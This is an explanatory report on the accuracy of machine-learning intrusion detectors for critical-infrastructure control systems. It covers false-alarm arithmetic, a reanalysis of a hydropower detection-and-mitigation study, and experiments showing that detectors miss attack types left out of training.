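# How reliably AI tools detect cyber threats to critical infrastructure, and how to check their suggested responses

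## What the tools do and how their errors are counted

Power stations, waterworks, pipelines and railways depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as turbines, valves and breakers. Attackers who reach these devices can interrupt public services or damage equipment. Some operators (the people and organisations that run the physical systems and are responsible for their safety) monitor their networks and plant data with software that learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it as possible attacks. Some of these tools also propose or start a response. The tools can miss attacks or raise false alarms, and either error may have physical consequences.

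### Why a wrong action in a plant is costly

Most OT is built around control loops. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target and sends commands to an actuator, such as a pump or a valve, which changes the process. The loop then repeats, with each cycle taking anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. Staff monitor the process on operator displays, where they can also change the targets.

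NIST, the US standards institute, contrasts such systems with office computing in its 2023 guide to OT security. Restarting is an ordinary fix for a malfunctioning office computer, but it may not be an option for a controller because the process it runs cannot pause, and plant staff often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. The equipment also stays in place for 10 to 15 years or longer, and much of it lacks the memory or computing power for added security software. The main concern in an office is data, whereas in a plant human safety comes first, followed by the process. NIST therefore says, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

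A fault in one system can also spread to others. In an example from NIST, a disruption of the microwave links used to supervise a power grid leaves staff unable to monitor or control it. A large generating unit goes offline, a transmission substation loses power, and the imbalance grows into a blackout that affects refineries, water treatment and pipelines. This sequence doesn't require an attacker, and a defender could start it by cutting the same links because an alarm pointed to them.

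Plants have older protections. A safety instrumented system, often separate from the ordinary controls, brings the process to a safe state when measurements cross preset limits. NIST recommends designs that can step down from full automation to emergency operation, in which people do more, and then to manual operation. A fallback is a safe way of running the plant, such as emergency or manual operation, when the tool or its data cannot be trusted.

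### From a reading to a suggestion

Suppose the sensor in a town's water tank reports the same level for ten minutes while the pump filling the tank is running. The reading goes to the controller, which keeps the pump on. It also goes to the control centre as a network packet. The tool's detector, which classifies data as normal or as a possible attack, works from a copy of the reading.

The raw copy is of little use by itself. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) explains that designers first reduce the data to features, a compact set of numbers that carry the relevant information. For network traffic, these may be the number of packets in an exchange, their average size or the time between them. Some tools also read the packets' contents, although encryption and the volume of traffic often make this difficult. For the tank, useful features would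 include the level, the measured inflow and the state of the pump. A detector usually computes features over a short period, called a window, of perhaps a minute.

The detector calculates a score from the features. One common method is to forecast the next values from past normal operation and measure how much the actual values differ from the forecast. Here the inflow implies a rising level but the reported level is flat, so the score is high. If the score exceeds a threshold that engineers have set, the tool raises an alarm. The alarm goes to a security analyst, who investigates alarms from computer and network monitoring, often through a system that gathers alerts and logs from many sources.

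Some tools then add a mitigation suggestion, an action meant to stop or limit the attack. For the tank, a tool might suggest ignoring the level sensor and having the controller use an estimate based on inflow. This is a good suggestion if an attacker has frozen the reading so that the tank overflows. But a burst pipe downstream could produce the same flat reading, and in that case the reading would be correct. The estimate would show a full tank, the controller would stop the pump, and the town would run out of water. The detector would have correctly flagged something unusual, but the suggestion would be wrong because it treated the reading as false.

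Detectors differ in where they run and what data they receive. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in six other countries, describes how AI is used at each level of a plant. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies locally. At higher levels, models check supervisory data for early signs of equipment trouble or give operators recommendations. Threat detection that combines plant data with office data typically runs on the business network, where large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are also mostly found. A detector that receives only network traffic has no inflow figure to compare with the tank's level.

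### Known attacks and unfamiliar behaviour

Signature detection flags data that match the known pattern of a past attack. Rimmer and colleagues give the example of Snort, an open-source tool that compares network packets with a database of malicious patterns, such as a web request for the file that lists a Linux server's user accounts. When a signature matches, the analyst knows which attack to look for, but this method can't detect an attack that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection flags data that depart from a learned or specified model of normal operation. It can catch new attacks, but it will also flag harmless activity that is new.

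In supervised training, developers give the software examples labelled as normal or as a particular attack, and it learns to tell them apart. The result is close to signature detection, except that the software extracts the patterns itself. This approach assumes that the examples already include every type of attack that will ever matter, which Rimmer and colleagues call a closed world. Labelled attacks are also expensive to obtain and always scarce beside normal data, so a classifier trained on them tends to mistake attacks for normal activity. Developers can simulate more attacks to even out the numbers, but this helps only as far as the simulations resemble real intrusions.

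The alternative is to train on normal data alone. This suits a plant, which has years of normal records and possibly no examples of attacks. However, Rimmer and colleagues describe assumptions behind this method that can easily fail at a working site. The training data must be free of attacks, or the detector will treat the activity of an intruder who was already present as normal. Attacks must look different from normal operation, or the detector will miss them. Unusual behaviour must also be malicious, because otherwise maintenance work, a new pump or an exceptionally cold week will cause false alarms. Commercial products very rarely rely on anomaly detection alone and mostly combine it with signatures.

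A trained detector can also become less accurate after installation, because the plant, the network or the attacks change while the patterns it learned stay the same. This is called drift, and it can cause more missed attacks, more false alarms or both.

### Four outcomes and three rates

For every window there are four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN): a missed attack |
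| Normal operation | False positive (FP): a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

Three rates follow from these counts:

- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attack windows that the detector flags. Other names are recall and true-positive rate.
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal windows that it wrongly flags, also called the false-positive rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real attacks.

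The detection rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the detector flag more attacks but also more normal windows. Both rates are 100% if the detector flags everything and zero if it flags nothing. A detection rate is therefore almost meaningless without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

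All of these figures depend on the data behind them. In some test collections, normal operation comes from one recording and attacks from another. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) examines this weakness, mainly using a laboratory control system that runs a simulated chemical reactor. Detectors using the system's computer and network data could tell the two recordings apart before the first attack began, so a good score might reflect the change of recording. The researchers then kept the detectors and attack windows the same but compared the attacks with quiet periods from the same recording. For a detector combining the computer and network sources, the AUC dropped by as much as 0.54. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the largest drop left it at 0.46 or lower, which is no better than guessing. Measurements of the physical process,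 which had looked weaker, became the best single source. Lingering effects of the attacks in the quiet periods may explain part of the drop, and swapping the background had a smaller effect on a second collection.

The results depend, too, on whether windows or attacks are counted. Sixty attack windows may be sixty brief attacks or a single attack lasting an hour, and in the second case one early alarm could be enough. Ozbek and colleagues also show that counting attacks can make a detector look better than it is, because if any overlap counts as a detection, one very long alarm can count as detecting several separate attacks.

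### Why most alarms can be false

The person receiving an alarm cares about precision, which depends on the base rate (how common attacks are among everything the detector examines) as well as on the detector itself.

Suppose a detector classifies a year of data in one-minute windows, and 60 of the 525,600 windows contain an attack. With a detection rate of 95%, it flags 57 of the 60 and misses three. A false-alarm rate of only 0.1% still produces about 526 false alarms from the 525,540 normal windows. Of the roughly 583 alarms, 57 are real, a precision of about 10%.

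| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57 | 5,255 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | 57 | 526 | about 10% |
| 0.01% | 57 | 53 | about 52% |

With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

In the example, b is 60/525,600, or roughly 0.0001. The first term can never be larger than b, whereas the factor in front of f is almost 1, so precision depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. Detecting every attack (d = 100%) would raise precision only from 9.8% to 10.2%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth instead would raise it to 52%.

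Overall accuracy, the share of windows classified correctly, does not show any of this. The detector in the example is 99.9% accurate, but a device that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. The share of silent windows that contain an attack can also mislead. It is only about one in 175,000, but mainly because attacks are so rare. At a site that has no attacks all year, every alarm is false, however good the detector is.

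*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduced this reasoning to the field. The fallacy is the tendency to ignore the base rate. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick.

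Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate but a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share would be 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson judged that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. He acknowledged that the intrusion figures were assumptions. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, so he relied on research on power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that people stop trusting a device well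 before half its alarms are false.

The 1 in 100,000 requirement changes with the base rate and the length of the window, but a site can use the same method with its own alarm budget, the number of false alarms its staff decide in advance that they can handle. With one-minute windows, a budget of one false alarm a week allows a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000. Engineers can set the threshold to meet that rate and then see what detection rate is left. The calculation is cautious in one respect, since false alarms tend to come in runs and staff may deal with twenty consecutive flagged minutes as one event. CISA also advises operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives.

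### Why success elsewhere carries over poorly

Machine learning recognises handwriting and filters spam very well, but it has difficulty detecting intrusions. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave an influential explanation in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They started by observing that researchers had published many anomaly detectors, but hardly anyone was running them on working networks.

Their central argument is that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity. It would need a nearly complete picture of what is normal to recognise everything else as abnormal. This is difficult for network traffic, whose volume and composition vary widely even when nothing is wrong.

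Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in book recommendation. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion may do serious damage. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between the detector's report that something is unusual and the analyst's need to know what it means. The water tank example shows how much can go wrong because of this gap. Realistic test data are scarce because real traffic is sensitive, and attackers adapt to defences. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to aim at a narrow, well-defined threat and to understand why a detector works before trusting its scores, but they did not reject the approach.

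How far this applies to a plant is debatable. Water levels and turbine speeds are governed by physics and vary less erratically than internet traffic, so a usable baseline of normal behavior is probably easier to establish there. But errors can do more harm in a plant, because a mistaken response can act on machinery.

### Who acts on the suggestion

The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the tool is allowed to do about it. At the lowest level of autonomy, the tool only displays an alarm and perhaps a suggestion, and staff carry out whatever they decide to do. At the next level, it prepares an action and carries it out after a person approves. At the highest level, it acts alone, and staff may learn of the action only afterwards.

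With the detector from the worked example, an advisory tool would lead to about 526 needless investigations a year at the site. If the tool needs approval to act, about nine in ten of its requests would be mistaken, and safety would depend on whether the approver has the time and evidence to refuse them. A tool acting alone would carry out all 526 mistaken actions, which would be tolerable if the action is saving extra logs but hardly tolerable if it is isolating a pump controller.

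CISA similarly distinguishes passive systems from active ones. Recommendations from passive systems can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Active systems directly influence control, and problems with them can escalate before operators notice. CISA advises limiting active control without a human in the loop.

The argument for letting a tool act alone is speed. NIST observes that some control tasks are too fast for people to perform reliably, and safety instrumented systems have long acted without human approval. But these systems respond to limits that engineers set in advance for a specific hazard, whereas a learned detector responds to a statistical estimate of what is unusual. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, writes that researchers in the late 1980s already wanted to combine signature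 and anomaly detection in systems trustworthy enough to respond to intrusions unsupervised. Those researchers conceded that this would take much more research, and a decade later Axelsson added in a footnote that much research was still needed.

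## A hydropower tool that detects attacks and corrects for them

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government laboratory formerly called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), is developing a tool to detect and counter attacks on hydropower plants. It is called the Cybersecurity Situational Awareness Tool for Hydropower (CYSAT-Hydro). In the one published test that NLR lists for it, the software acted on its own. When it detected a falsified control signal, it replaced the signal within seconds, and if the attack continued, it stopped the plant from following the signal at all.

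### Parts, purpose and status

According to NLR's *Cybersecurity Situational Awareness Tool for Hydropower*, a web page last updated in May 2026, the tool combines two detectors. One finds known attacks by applying rules to the supervisory traffic between control centres and equipment, and the other uses machine learning to find stealthier attacks. A mitigation component restores grid operation after an attack. Other parts calculate the technical and economic effects on the grid and show events to staff on a web dashboard. The tool can also sit on the line between two existing devices (a "bump in the wire"), where it could change messages as well as copy them.

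*At the Intersection of Hydropower and Cybersecurity* (Meehan, 2024) explains that owners increasingly pair small hydropower plants with batteries and connect them to outside networks to sell services to the grid, and that each connection gives attackers another way in. Vivek Kumar Singh, one of the tool's developers, told Meehan that an attack that shut a plant for five hours could cost its operator a huge amount and affect flood control and local water supplies. Meehan describes a tool that informs operators and helps them restore the grid, which is a more modest role than the software had in the published test. NLR does not specify which corrections the finished tool would make without approval.

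In August 2024, Meehan wrote that development was reaching its final stages. The laboratory planned to release the tool as open-source software and was looking for a field demonstration. In May 2026, NLR still described its researchers as "developing" the tool. NLR reports tests on its cyber range, a facility for staging attacks away from working equipment, but no release or field trial. Its industry advisers include the grid operator PJM Interconnection and the equipment maker Eaton. The public figures on accuracy come from a simulation in *Anomaly Detection and Mitigation for Dynamic Frequency Regulation in Hydropower-Battery Systems* (Singh, Hossain and Tucker, 2024). The simulation covers the machine-learning detector and the corrections but not the tool's other parts.

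### The signal and the simulated plant

Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment. PJM, the largest regional grid operator in the United States, continuously calculates the imbalance in its area and sends participating plants a regulation signal to raise or lower their output. It pays them for following the signal. Until October 2025 there were two such signals, according to *Reliability Assessment of Regulating Reserve Product Bifurcation in PJM* (Bhattacharjee, Benner and colleagues, 2026). Reg A left out the fast fluctuations and suited slower plants, while Reg D kept them and suited fast, flexible equipment such as batteries. Singh and colleagues used Reg A, which arrives every two seconds.

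The signal travels through an encrypted tunnel, which protects it from outsiders in transit. Singh and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who is already inside the control centre's network. The plant then receives a false number through the same tunnel, and the encryption does not reveal that it is false. The study leaves out PJM's own defences against such an attacker.

The simulated plant has a 30-megavolt-ampere hydropower unit and a 3.9-megawatt battery. It multiplies the signal by 10 to set the total regulation power, then assigns 70% to hydropower and the rest to the battery, which also covers any hydropower shortfall. A false signal therefore changes the output of both. For example, assuming the multiplier is in megawatts, a signal of 0.5 requires 5 megawatts of regulation, with 3.5 from hydropower and 1.5 from the battery. If the turbine produces only 3 megawatts, the battery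 also supplies the missing 0.5, for a total of 2.

The rest of the grid consists of only two connection points and two ordinary loads of 7.5 megawatts each. Singh and colleagues used a PJM recording from 4 May 2014 as the regulation signal.

### Twenty-four attacks and six classifiers

Most of the attacks alter the signal. In the other two, the attacker opens a circuit breaker and disconnects something.

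| Attack | What the attacker does | Variations | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | Adds repeated pulses to the signal | 3 pulse lengths × 4 periods | 12 |
| Ramp | Makes the signal drift up or down | 4 slopes in each direction | 8 |
| Scaling | Rescales the signal | 2 settings | 2 |
| Load tripping | Disconnects a 7.5-megawatt load | None | 1 |
| Line tripping | Disconnects the battery | None | 1 |

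Singh and colleagues also varied the ordinary load from 14 to 18 megawatts to create 20 operating points. They labelled the resulting samples, used 70% to train the classifiers and kept 30% for testing. The detector receives five measurements: the outputs of the hydropower unit and the battery, the power at each of the two connection points, and the battery's state of charge. It doesn't receive the regulation signal, so it has to identify a false signal from the plant's response. A genuine but unusually steep signal might therefore look much like a ramp attack.

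They compared six ways of classifying the samples. Logistic regression, the simplest, adds up weighted measurements. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and a random forest combines the predictions of many trees. K-nearest neighbours compares a new sample with the most similar training samples. A support vector classifier finds the boundary that best separates the classes. The sixth was a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units each.

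The network did best at telling attacks from normal operation, but the random forest did best at choosing among six labels (normal operation and the five attacks in the table).

| Classifier and task | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, attack or normal | 96.17% | 86.48% | 97.86% | 91.10% |
| Logistic regression, attack or normal | 85.69% | 49.90% | 42.91% | 46.14% |
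| Random forest, six labels | 82.39% | 79.27% | 84.25% | 81.50% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

The classifier's training was supervised, so its scores apply to the kinds of attack in the training data. Load tripping and line tripping had only one case each, and any test sample of them came from an event that was also in the training data, differing at most in load. To test how a detector handles unfamiliar attacks, researchers need to leave whole types of attack out of training.

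### What the network's recall means

The 86.48% recall cannot be the share of attack samples the network flagged, because that would be inconsistent with the other published scores. With that recall and a precision of 97.86%, F1 would be 91.82%, but Singh and colleagues report 91.10%.

The share of attacks in the test gives a second check. Call this share a, the recall R and the precision P. Missed attacks make up (1 − R) × a of all samples, and false alarms make up R × a × (1/P − 1). Together they are all the errors, so they must add up to 100% minus the accuracy:

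- Neural network: 0.1352a + 0.0189a = 0.0383, so a is 24.9%.
- Logistic regression: 0.5010a + 0.6639a = 0.1431, so a is 12.3%.

The two results are plausible separately but seem incompatible. One implies that 24.9% of the test samples were attacks and the other implies 12.3%, yet both classifiers were presumably tested on the same samples.

Singh and colleagues may have calculated each score separately for the attack samples and the normal samples and then averaged the two, which would resolve the contradiction. Scikit-Learn, one of the software libraries they used, offers this as a standard option. They do not say how they calculated the scores, so what follows is an inference from the numbers.

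The logistic regression results show how the averaging works. Singh and colleagues write that the model "failed to detect cyberattacks", which would make its recall for attacks zero. If it labelled nearly every normal sample correctly, its recall for normal operation was close to 100%, and the average is close to 50%, which matches the published 49.90%. Its precision for attacks was also zero, so the published average precision of 42.91% must be half of its precision for normal operation, which was then about 85.8%. This means about 86% of the samples it called normal were normal, and since it called almost every sample normal, about 14% of the test samples were attacks.

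If the network flagged no normal samples, its recall would be 100% for normal operation and 2 × 86.48% − 100%, or about 73%, for attacks.

This reading also works with whole numbers of samples. Singh and colleagues report 6,726 samples in total. If 951 were attacks and 5,775 were normal, the counts below reproduce all eight published scores, assuming the researchers cut off the extra decimals instead of rounding.

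| | Attack samples flagged (of 951) | Normal samples flagged (of 5,775) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 694 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 11 |

The network's scores work out as follows:

- Accuracy: (694 + 5,775) / 6,726 = 96.17%.
- Recall: the average of 694/951 (72.97%) and 5,775/5,775 (100%) is 86.48%.
- Precision: the average of 694/694 (100%) and 5,775/6,032 (95.73%) is 97.86%. The 6,032 are all the samples that the network called normal, including 257 missed attacks.
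- F1: the average of 84.37% for attacks and 97.82% for normal operation is 91.10%.

On this reading, the network missed 27% of the attack samples, twice as many as the published recall suggests, and raised almost no false alarms. Logistic regression detected none of the attacks, despite an accuracy of nearly 86%.

The network may have missed a smaller share of whole attacks. That depends on whether its misses were scattered across attacks or concentrated in particular ones, such as the gentlest ramps, and Singh and colleagues do not break the results down by attack.

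### How many false alarms a day the test leaves possible

The detector raised no false alarms in 5,775 normal samples, which is a good result. But at one sample every two seconds, they cover little more than three hours of operation, and a detector running at that rate makes 43,200 decisions a day.

Statisticians use the rule of three for cases like this. If the probability of a false alarm on any one sample is p, the probability of seeing none in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. A false-alarm rate higher than that would have produced at least one false alarm in more than 95% of such tests, so 3/n is a reasonable upper limit. Here it is 3/5,775, or about 0.05%, and

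3/5,775 × 43,200 ≈ 22 false alarms a day.

The true number may be zero. The test is simply too small to exclude 22.

This calculation assumes that the test set had 6,726 samples, but Singh and colleagues don't make clear whether that figure is the test set or the whole dataset. If it is the whole dataset, the test set was 30% of it, or 2,018 samples. About 1,733 of those would have been normal, which raises the limit to about 75 false alarms a day. The larger test set is more likely, because no whole number of correct answers out of 2,018 gives an accuracy of 96.17% or 85.69%. The rule also assumes that the samples are independent. Neighbouring moments in a simulation resemble each other, so the test probably provides less information than the same number of independent samples would, and the real limit is probably higher.

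Attacks made up about 14% of the test samples but would be far rarer at a plant. Even if someone attacked the plant for one minute every day, only 30 of the day's 43,200 samples would be attack samples. The network would flag about 22 of them, and if it also raised 22 false alarms, only half of its alarms would be real. An operator willing to accept one false alarm a week could use the rule of three to work out how much testing would confirm that rate. A week has 302,400 samples, so the network would have to process three times as many normal samples, or about three weeks of operation, without a false alarm.

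Those weeks would have to be recent. PJM merged Reg A and Reg D into one signal on 1 October 2025, so plants that used to follow Reg A now follow a signal designed for both fast and slow equipment. PJM also planned to split the service into separate upward and downward products on 1 December 2026, two months later than first planned (Olaleye, 2026, *Regulation Redesign Phase 2 Timeline & Testing Update*). The signal would still be called RegA, but a plant that sells only the upward product would receive one that never goes below zero. A detector trained on the 2014 recording has no examples of normal operation under either arrangement, so its false-alarm rate could be quite different.

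### Two corrections fixed in advance

When the detector reports an altered signal, fixed rules determine the response. For a short attack, the software replaces the live signal with the average of the last ten readings it classified as uncorrupted. If the attack lasts longer than a threshold, the hydropower unit and the battery switch to local mode, in which they do not respond to Reg A and provide no regulation.

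Averaging keeps the plant close to its previous output. If the last ten readings climbed steadily from 0.30 to 0.48, their average is 0.39. With the multiplier of 10, the plant drops from 4.8 to 3.9 megawatts, although the grid probably needs more. This error is small compared with what an attacker could cause by reversing the signal, but it grows as the real signal moves away from the old average, which is a good reason to limit how long the tool uses the average.

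Singh and colleagues set the threshold at 15 seconds. At a real site, grid operators or substation engineers would choose it beforehand, after studying the grid and its equipment. The software has no other responses, and staff can examine both before installing it. This makes its behaviour much easier to predict than that of a tool that composes a new response to each incident.

The clock, however, depends on the detector. Fifteen seconds contain seven or eight signals. If the network flags 73% of attack samples and its misses are independent, it will flag eight in a row only about 8% of the time. A clock that restarted after every miss would often fail to reach fifteen seconds during a long attack. Missed samples would also count as uncorrupted, so the attacker's values would enter the average. Singh and colleagues do not explain how their software handles such gaps.

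They tried both corrections on simulated pulse, ramp and scaling attacks. The attacks began at second 238 of the simulation, and the software responded at second 240. Their graphs compare the plant's output with and without the corrections. They conclude that averaging minimised the instability the attacks could cause, but they give no figure for the improvement.

The paper's reported times are also inconsistent. It describes the short attack as lasting 14 seconds, just under the 15-second threshold for local mode, but also as running from second 238 to second 262, which is 24 seconds and long enough to require local mode. An end at second 252 would fit, but the paper gives 262 more than once, including as the time after which the plant switched to local mode in the long attack. Under the stated threshold, that switch should have come at about second 253 or 255. It is therefore unclear how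 long the plant ran on the average, or whether the threshold worked as described.

### When the label is wrong

The software corrects only altered signals. If an attacker disconnects a load or the battery, the software does nothing, because Singh and colleagues assume that the grid can withstand the loss of any one component. The software therefore has to identify the type of attack, which the best classifier did correctly only 82.39% of the time.

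Confusing pulse, ramp and scaling attacks with one another would be harmless, because all three lead to the same correction. Mistaking an altered signal for a disconnected load is worse, since the software would let the plant keep following the attacker's signal. The opposite mistake could also do harm. If the battery's breaker opens and the classifier mistakes the sudden change in power for a ramp attack, the software replaces a genuine signal with an old average and, after 15 seconds, withdraws the hydropower unit. The grid then loses the turbine as well as the battery. The classifier mislabeled more than one in six samples, and the published scores do not show how many of these errors were of the harmful kinds.

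False alarms do more harm when they come in a row. A single one replaces the signal with a similar value for two seconds, so 22 spread over a day would hardly matter. But 22 in a row would last 44 seconds and put the plant in local mode. PJM would then have to find the missing regulation elsewhere, and the owner could lose income. Under the rules in PJM's *Regulation Redesign Phase 2 Open House* (2026), a plant earns no regulation credit for any five-minute interval in which its performance score is below 0.25, and a plant that withdraws itself scores zero.

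An operator would therefore want to check the evidence before the plant switches to local mode, and would need a way to switch it back. Singh and colleagues let the long attacks run to the end of the simulation, so they did not test how the plant returns to following the signal.

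## How detectors fare on attacks left out of training

Singh and colleagues tested the hydropower detector on the same kinds of attack they had used to train it. Many studies of industrial detectors have done this and reported detection rates of up to 99%, often while presenting the detector as a defence against previously unseen attacks. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested that claim in *A False Sense of Security?* by removing some attacks from the training data and measuring how many of the removed attacks three published detectors could still find.

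### The gas-pipeline experiment

The data come from a laboratory gas pipeline in which a controller regulates the pressure with a pump and a valve. The dataset contains 274,628 network packets, and about 22% of them belong to attacks. There are 35 types of attack, grouped into seven categories.

| Category | What the attacker does | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Simple false readings | Sends crude false pressure values | 4 |
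| Complex false readings | Sends more elaborate false values | 7 |
| State commands | Switches devices to another state | 5 |
| Parameter commands | Changes settings, such as the target pressure | 12 |
| Function-code commands | Sends types of command that normal operation never uses | 3 |
| Denial of service | Overloads a device with invalid messages | 1 |
| Reconnaissance | Scans for devices and what they can do | 3 |

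Kus and colleagues chose detectors whose code was public and whose scores other researchers had reproduced. The detectors were a random forest, a support vector machine, and a recurrent neural network, which processes packets in order and carries information from one to the next. The team divided the data into five equal parts, trained each detector on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The published detection rates are averages over the five rounds.

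They then ran two experiments that changed the training data. In the first, they moved every example of one attack type or category from the training data to the test data. A detector that had learned what normal operation looks like should still flag most of those packets. In the second, they kept only one attack type or category in the training data and moved all the others to the test data. This shows which attacks are similar enough that training on one helps detect another.

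### What the detectors missed

The random forest flagged 97.8% of the parameter commands when it had trained on them and 2.2% when it had not. For state commands, the recurrent network's detection rate fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Both detectors also did badly on denial of service, and in all three categories they dropped from above 90% to below 30%. The support vector machine kept a somewhat higher rate there but did worse than the other two on the remaining four categories. (In their abstract, Kus and colleagues give 3.2% as the low point instead of 2.2%, which makes no practical difference.)

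Precision hardly changed in any of these runs, so an engineer who looked only at precision would not have noticed that a whole category of attack was going undetected.

The exception was function-code commands. A function code is the number in a message that specifies which kind of operation a device should perform. Without any training on this category, the random forest detected 100% of these attacks, the recurrent network 99.9%, and the support vector machine 54.1%. In the second experiment, training on either this category or reconnaissance attacks alone generally gave a high detection rate on the other. Both categories use function codes that are absent from normal traffic, so the two successful detectors had apparently learned which codes the plant normally uses. This is anomaly detection, but checking messages against a short list of permitted codes would do the same job.

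Most of the other successes on unfamiliar attacks came from overlap with attacks in the training data. The random forest found 55.8% of the complex false readings when that category was left out of training. It found 55.0% when trained only on the simple false readings, so the other five categories had contributed almost nothing. Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors behaved much more like signature detection than anomaly detection.

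The overlap was also narrower than the categories suggest. Leaving out one of two parameter attacks that altered the target pressure did little harm as long as the other stayed in the training data, but neither helped the detectors recognise attacks on other settings. A supplier could therefore hold back a single variant and report that the detector caught it, but this would show very little about how well it detects new attacks.

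### False readings that look normal

Three of the simple false-reading attacks send random pressure values. Two of them send values far outside the plant's range, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors caught these without having trained on them. The third mostly sends values within the normal range, such as 7.52. All three detectors caught it much less often when Kus and colleagues left it out of training.

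The likely reason is that a detector needs only a loose limit to separate wild values from normal ones, and one that has learned only to flag enormous pressures will miss a false 7.52. Training only on the in-range attack worked better, as a random forest trained this way also detected many of the wild values. It presumably had to use other information in the traffic to recognise a false 7.52, and that information helped it detect the wild values too.

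This result is awkward for an operator because an ordinary limit alarm would catch a value of 6.9 × 10³¹ without machine learning, while an attacker who wants a tank to overflow would send a believable level.

Sometimes even training on an attack does not help, because the attack barely shows in the detector's data. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, trained a detector on traffic from electrical substations, using message headers but not the values inside the messages. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it caught 87% to 98% of the attacks that altered the structure of the traffic, but only 11% to 35% of those that altered the values. Attacks can also be hard to detect from physical measurements. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that three of the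 15 attacks in WADI, a dataset from a model water-distribution network, change the measurements by less than the ordinary noise in the process, so any detector trained without attack labels will struggle to find them.

### How neighbouring samples inflate a score

Kus and colleagues used one dataset and three detectors, all trained on labelled attacks. They also tried to include detectors from four other publications, but their enquiries brought one reply and no code, and they could not reproduce the published results when they rebuilt the detectors themselves. Their experiment shows that a detector can score above 90% and still miss nearly all instances of a new attack, but not how common this is.

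Scores for familiar attacks can also be too high when the data is split at random. Suppose an attacker freezes a tank's level reading at 61.3% for one minute, and the dataset has one reading per second. A random split that uses 80% of the samples for training puts about 48 of the 60 attack readings in the training data and 12 in the test data. A detector can then learn to treat 61.3% as a sign of an attack. It flags all 12 test readings, a perfect detection rate, but misses the whole attack if the next attacker freezes the level at 58.9%. Keeping all 60 readings on the same side of the split would have exposed the mistake.

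This is leakage between training and test data, and random splits make it almost unavoidable. With 20% of readings held out for testing, the chance that at least one of a reading's two neighbours is in the training data is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The hydropower paper also splits its data randomly, so it may have the same problem.

Hoque and colleagues measured the effect on 1,529 half-second windows of power-grid data. Their random forest had to distinguish normal operation from five kinds of attack, and its average F1 depended on how they split the windows:

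| How they split the data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled at random | 0.96 |
| In unbroken blocks of time | 0.93 |
| Trained on earlier data, tested on the next block (average of eight tests) | 0.88 |
| Trained on the first 75%, tested on the last 25% | 0.80 |

They attribute the first drop, of 0.03, to leakage and most of the rest to changes in the data over time. A neural network that also used the four preceding windows had the best shuffled score, 0.99. It fell to 0.87 in the tests on later blocks, below the random forest, so choosing a detector by its shuffled score would have been a mistake.

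In these data, each kind of attack comes from its own recording, so even after a split by time, a detector can identify the recording instead of the attack, as in the reactor data that Ozbek and colleagues examined. A stricter method is to put each whole recording in either the training data or the test data. Roy and Minu (2026) did this in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, using 126 recordings of traffic from internet-connected devices. A random split gave detection rates up to 14 percentage points higher than theirs. Even with the recordings separated this way, giving one detector the time of each connection raised its average F1 from 92.58% to 99.28%. The researchers who made the recordings had staged each kind of attack in its own period, so the detector could infer the kind of attack from the date.

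### Unfamiliar attacks without the inflation

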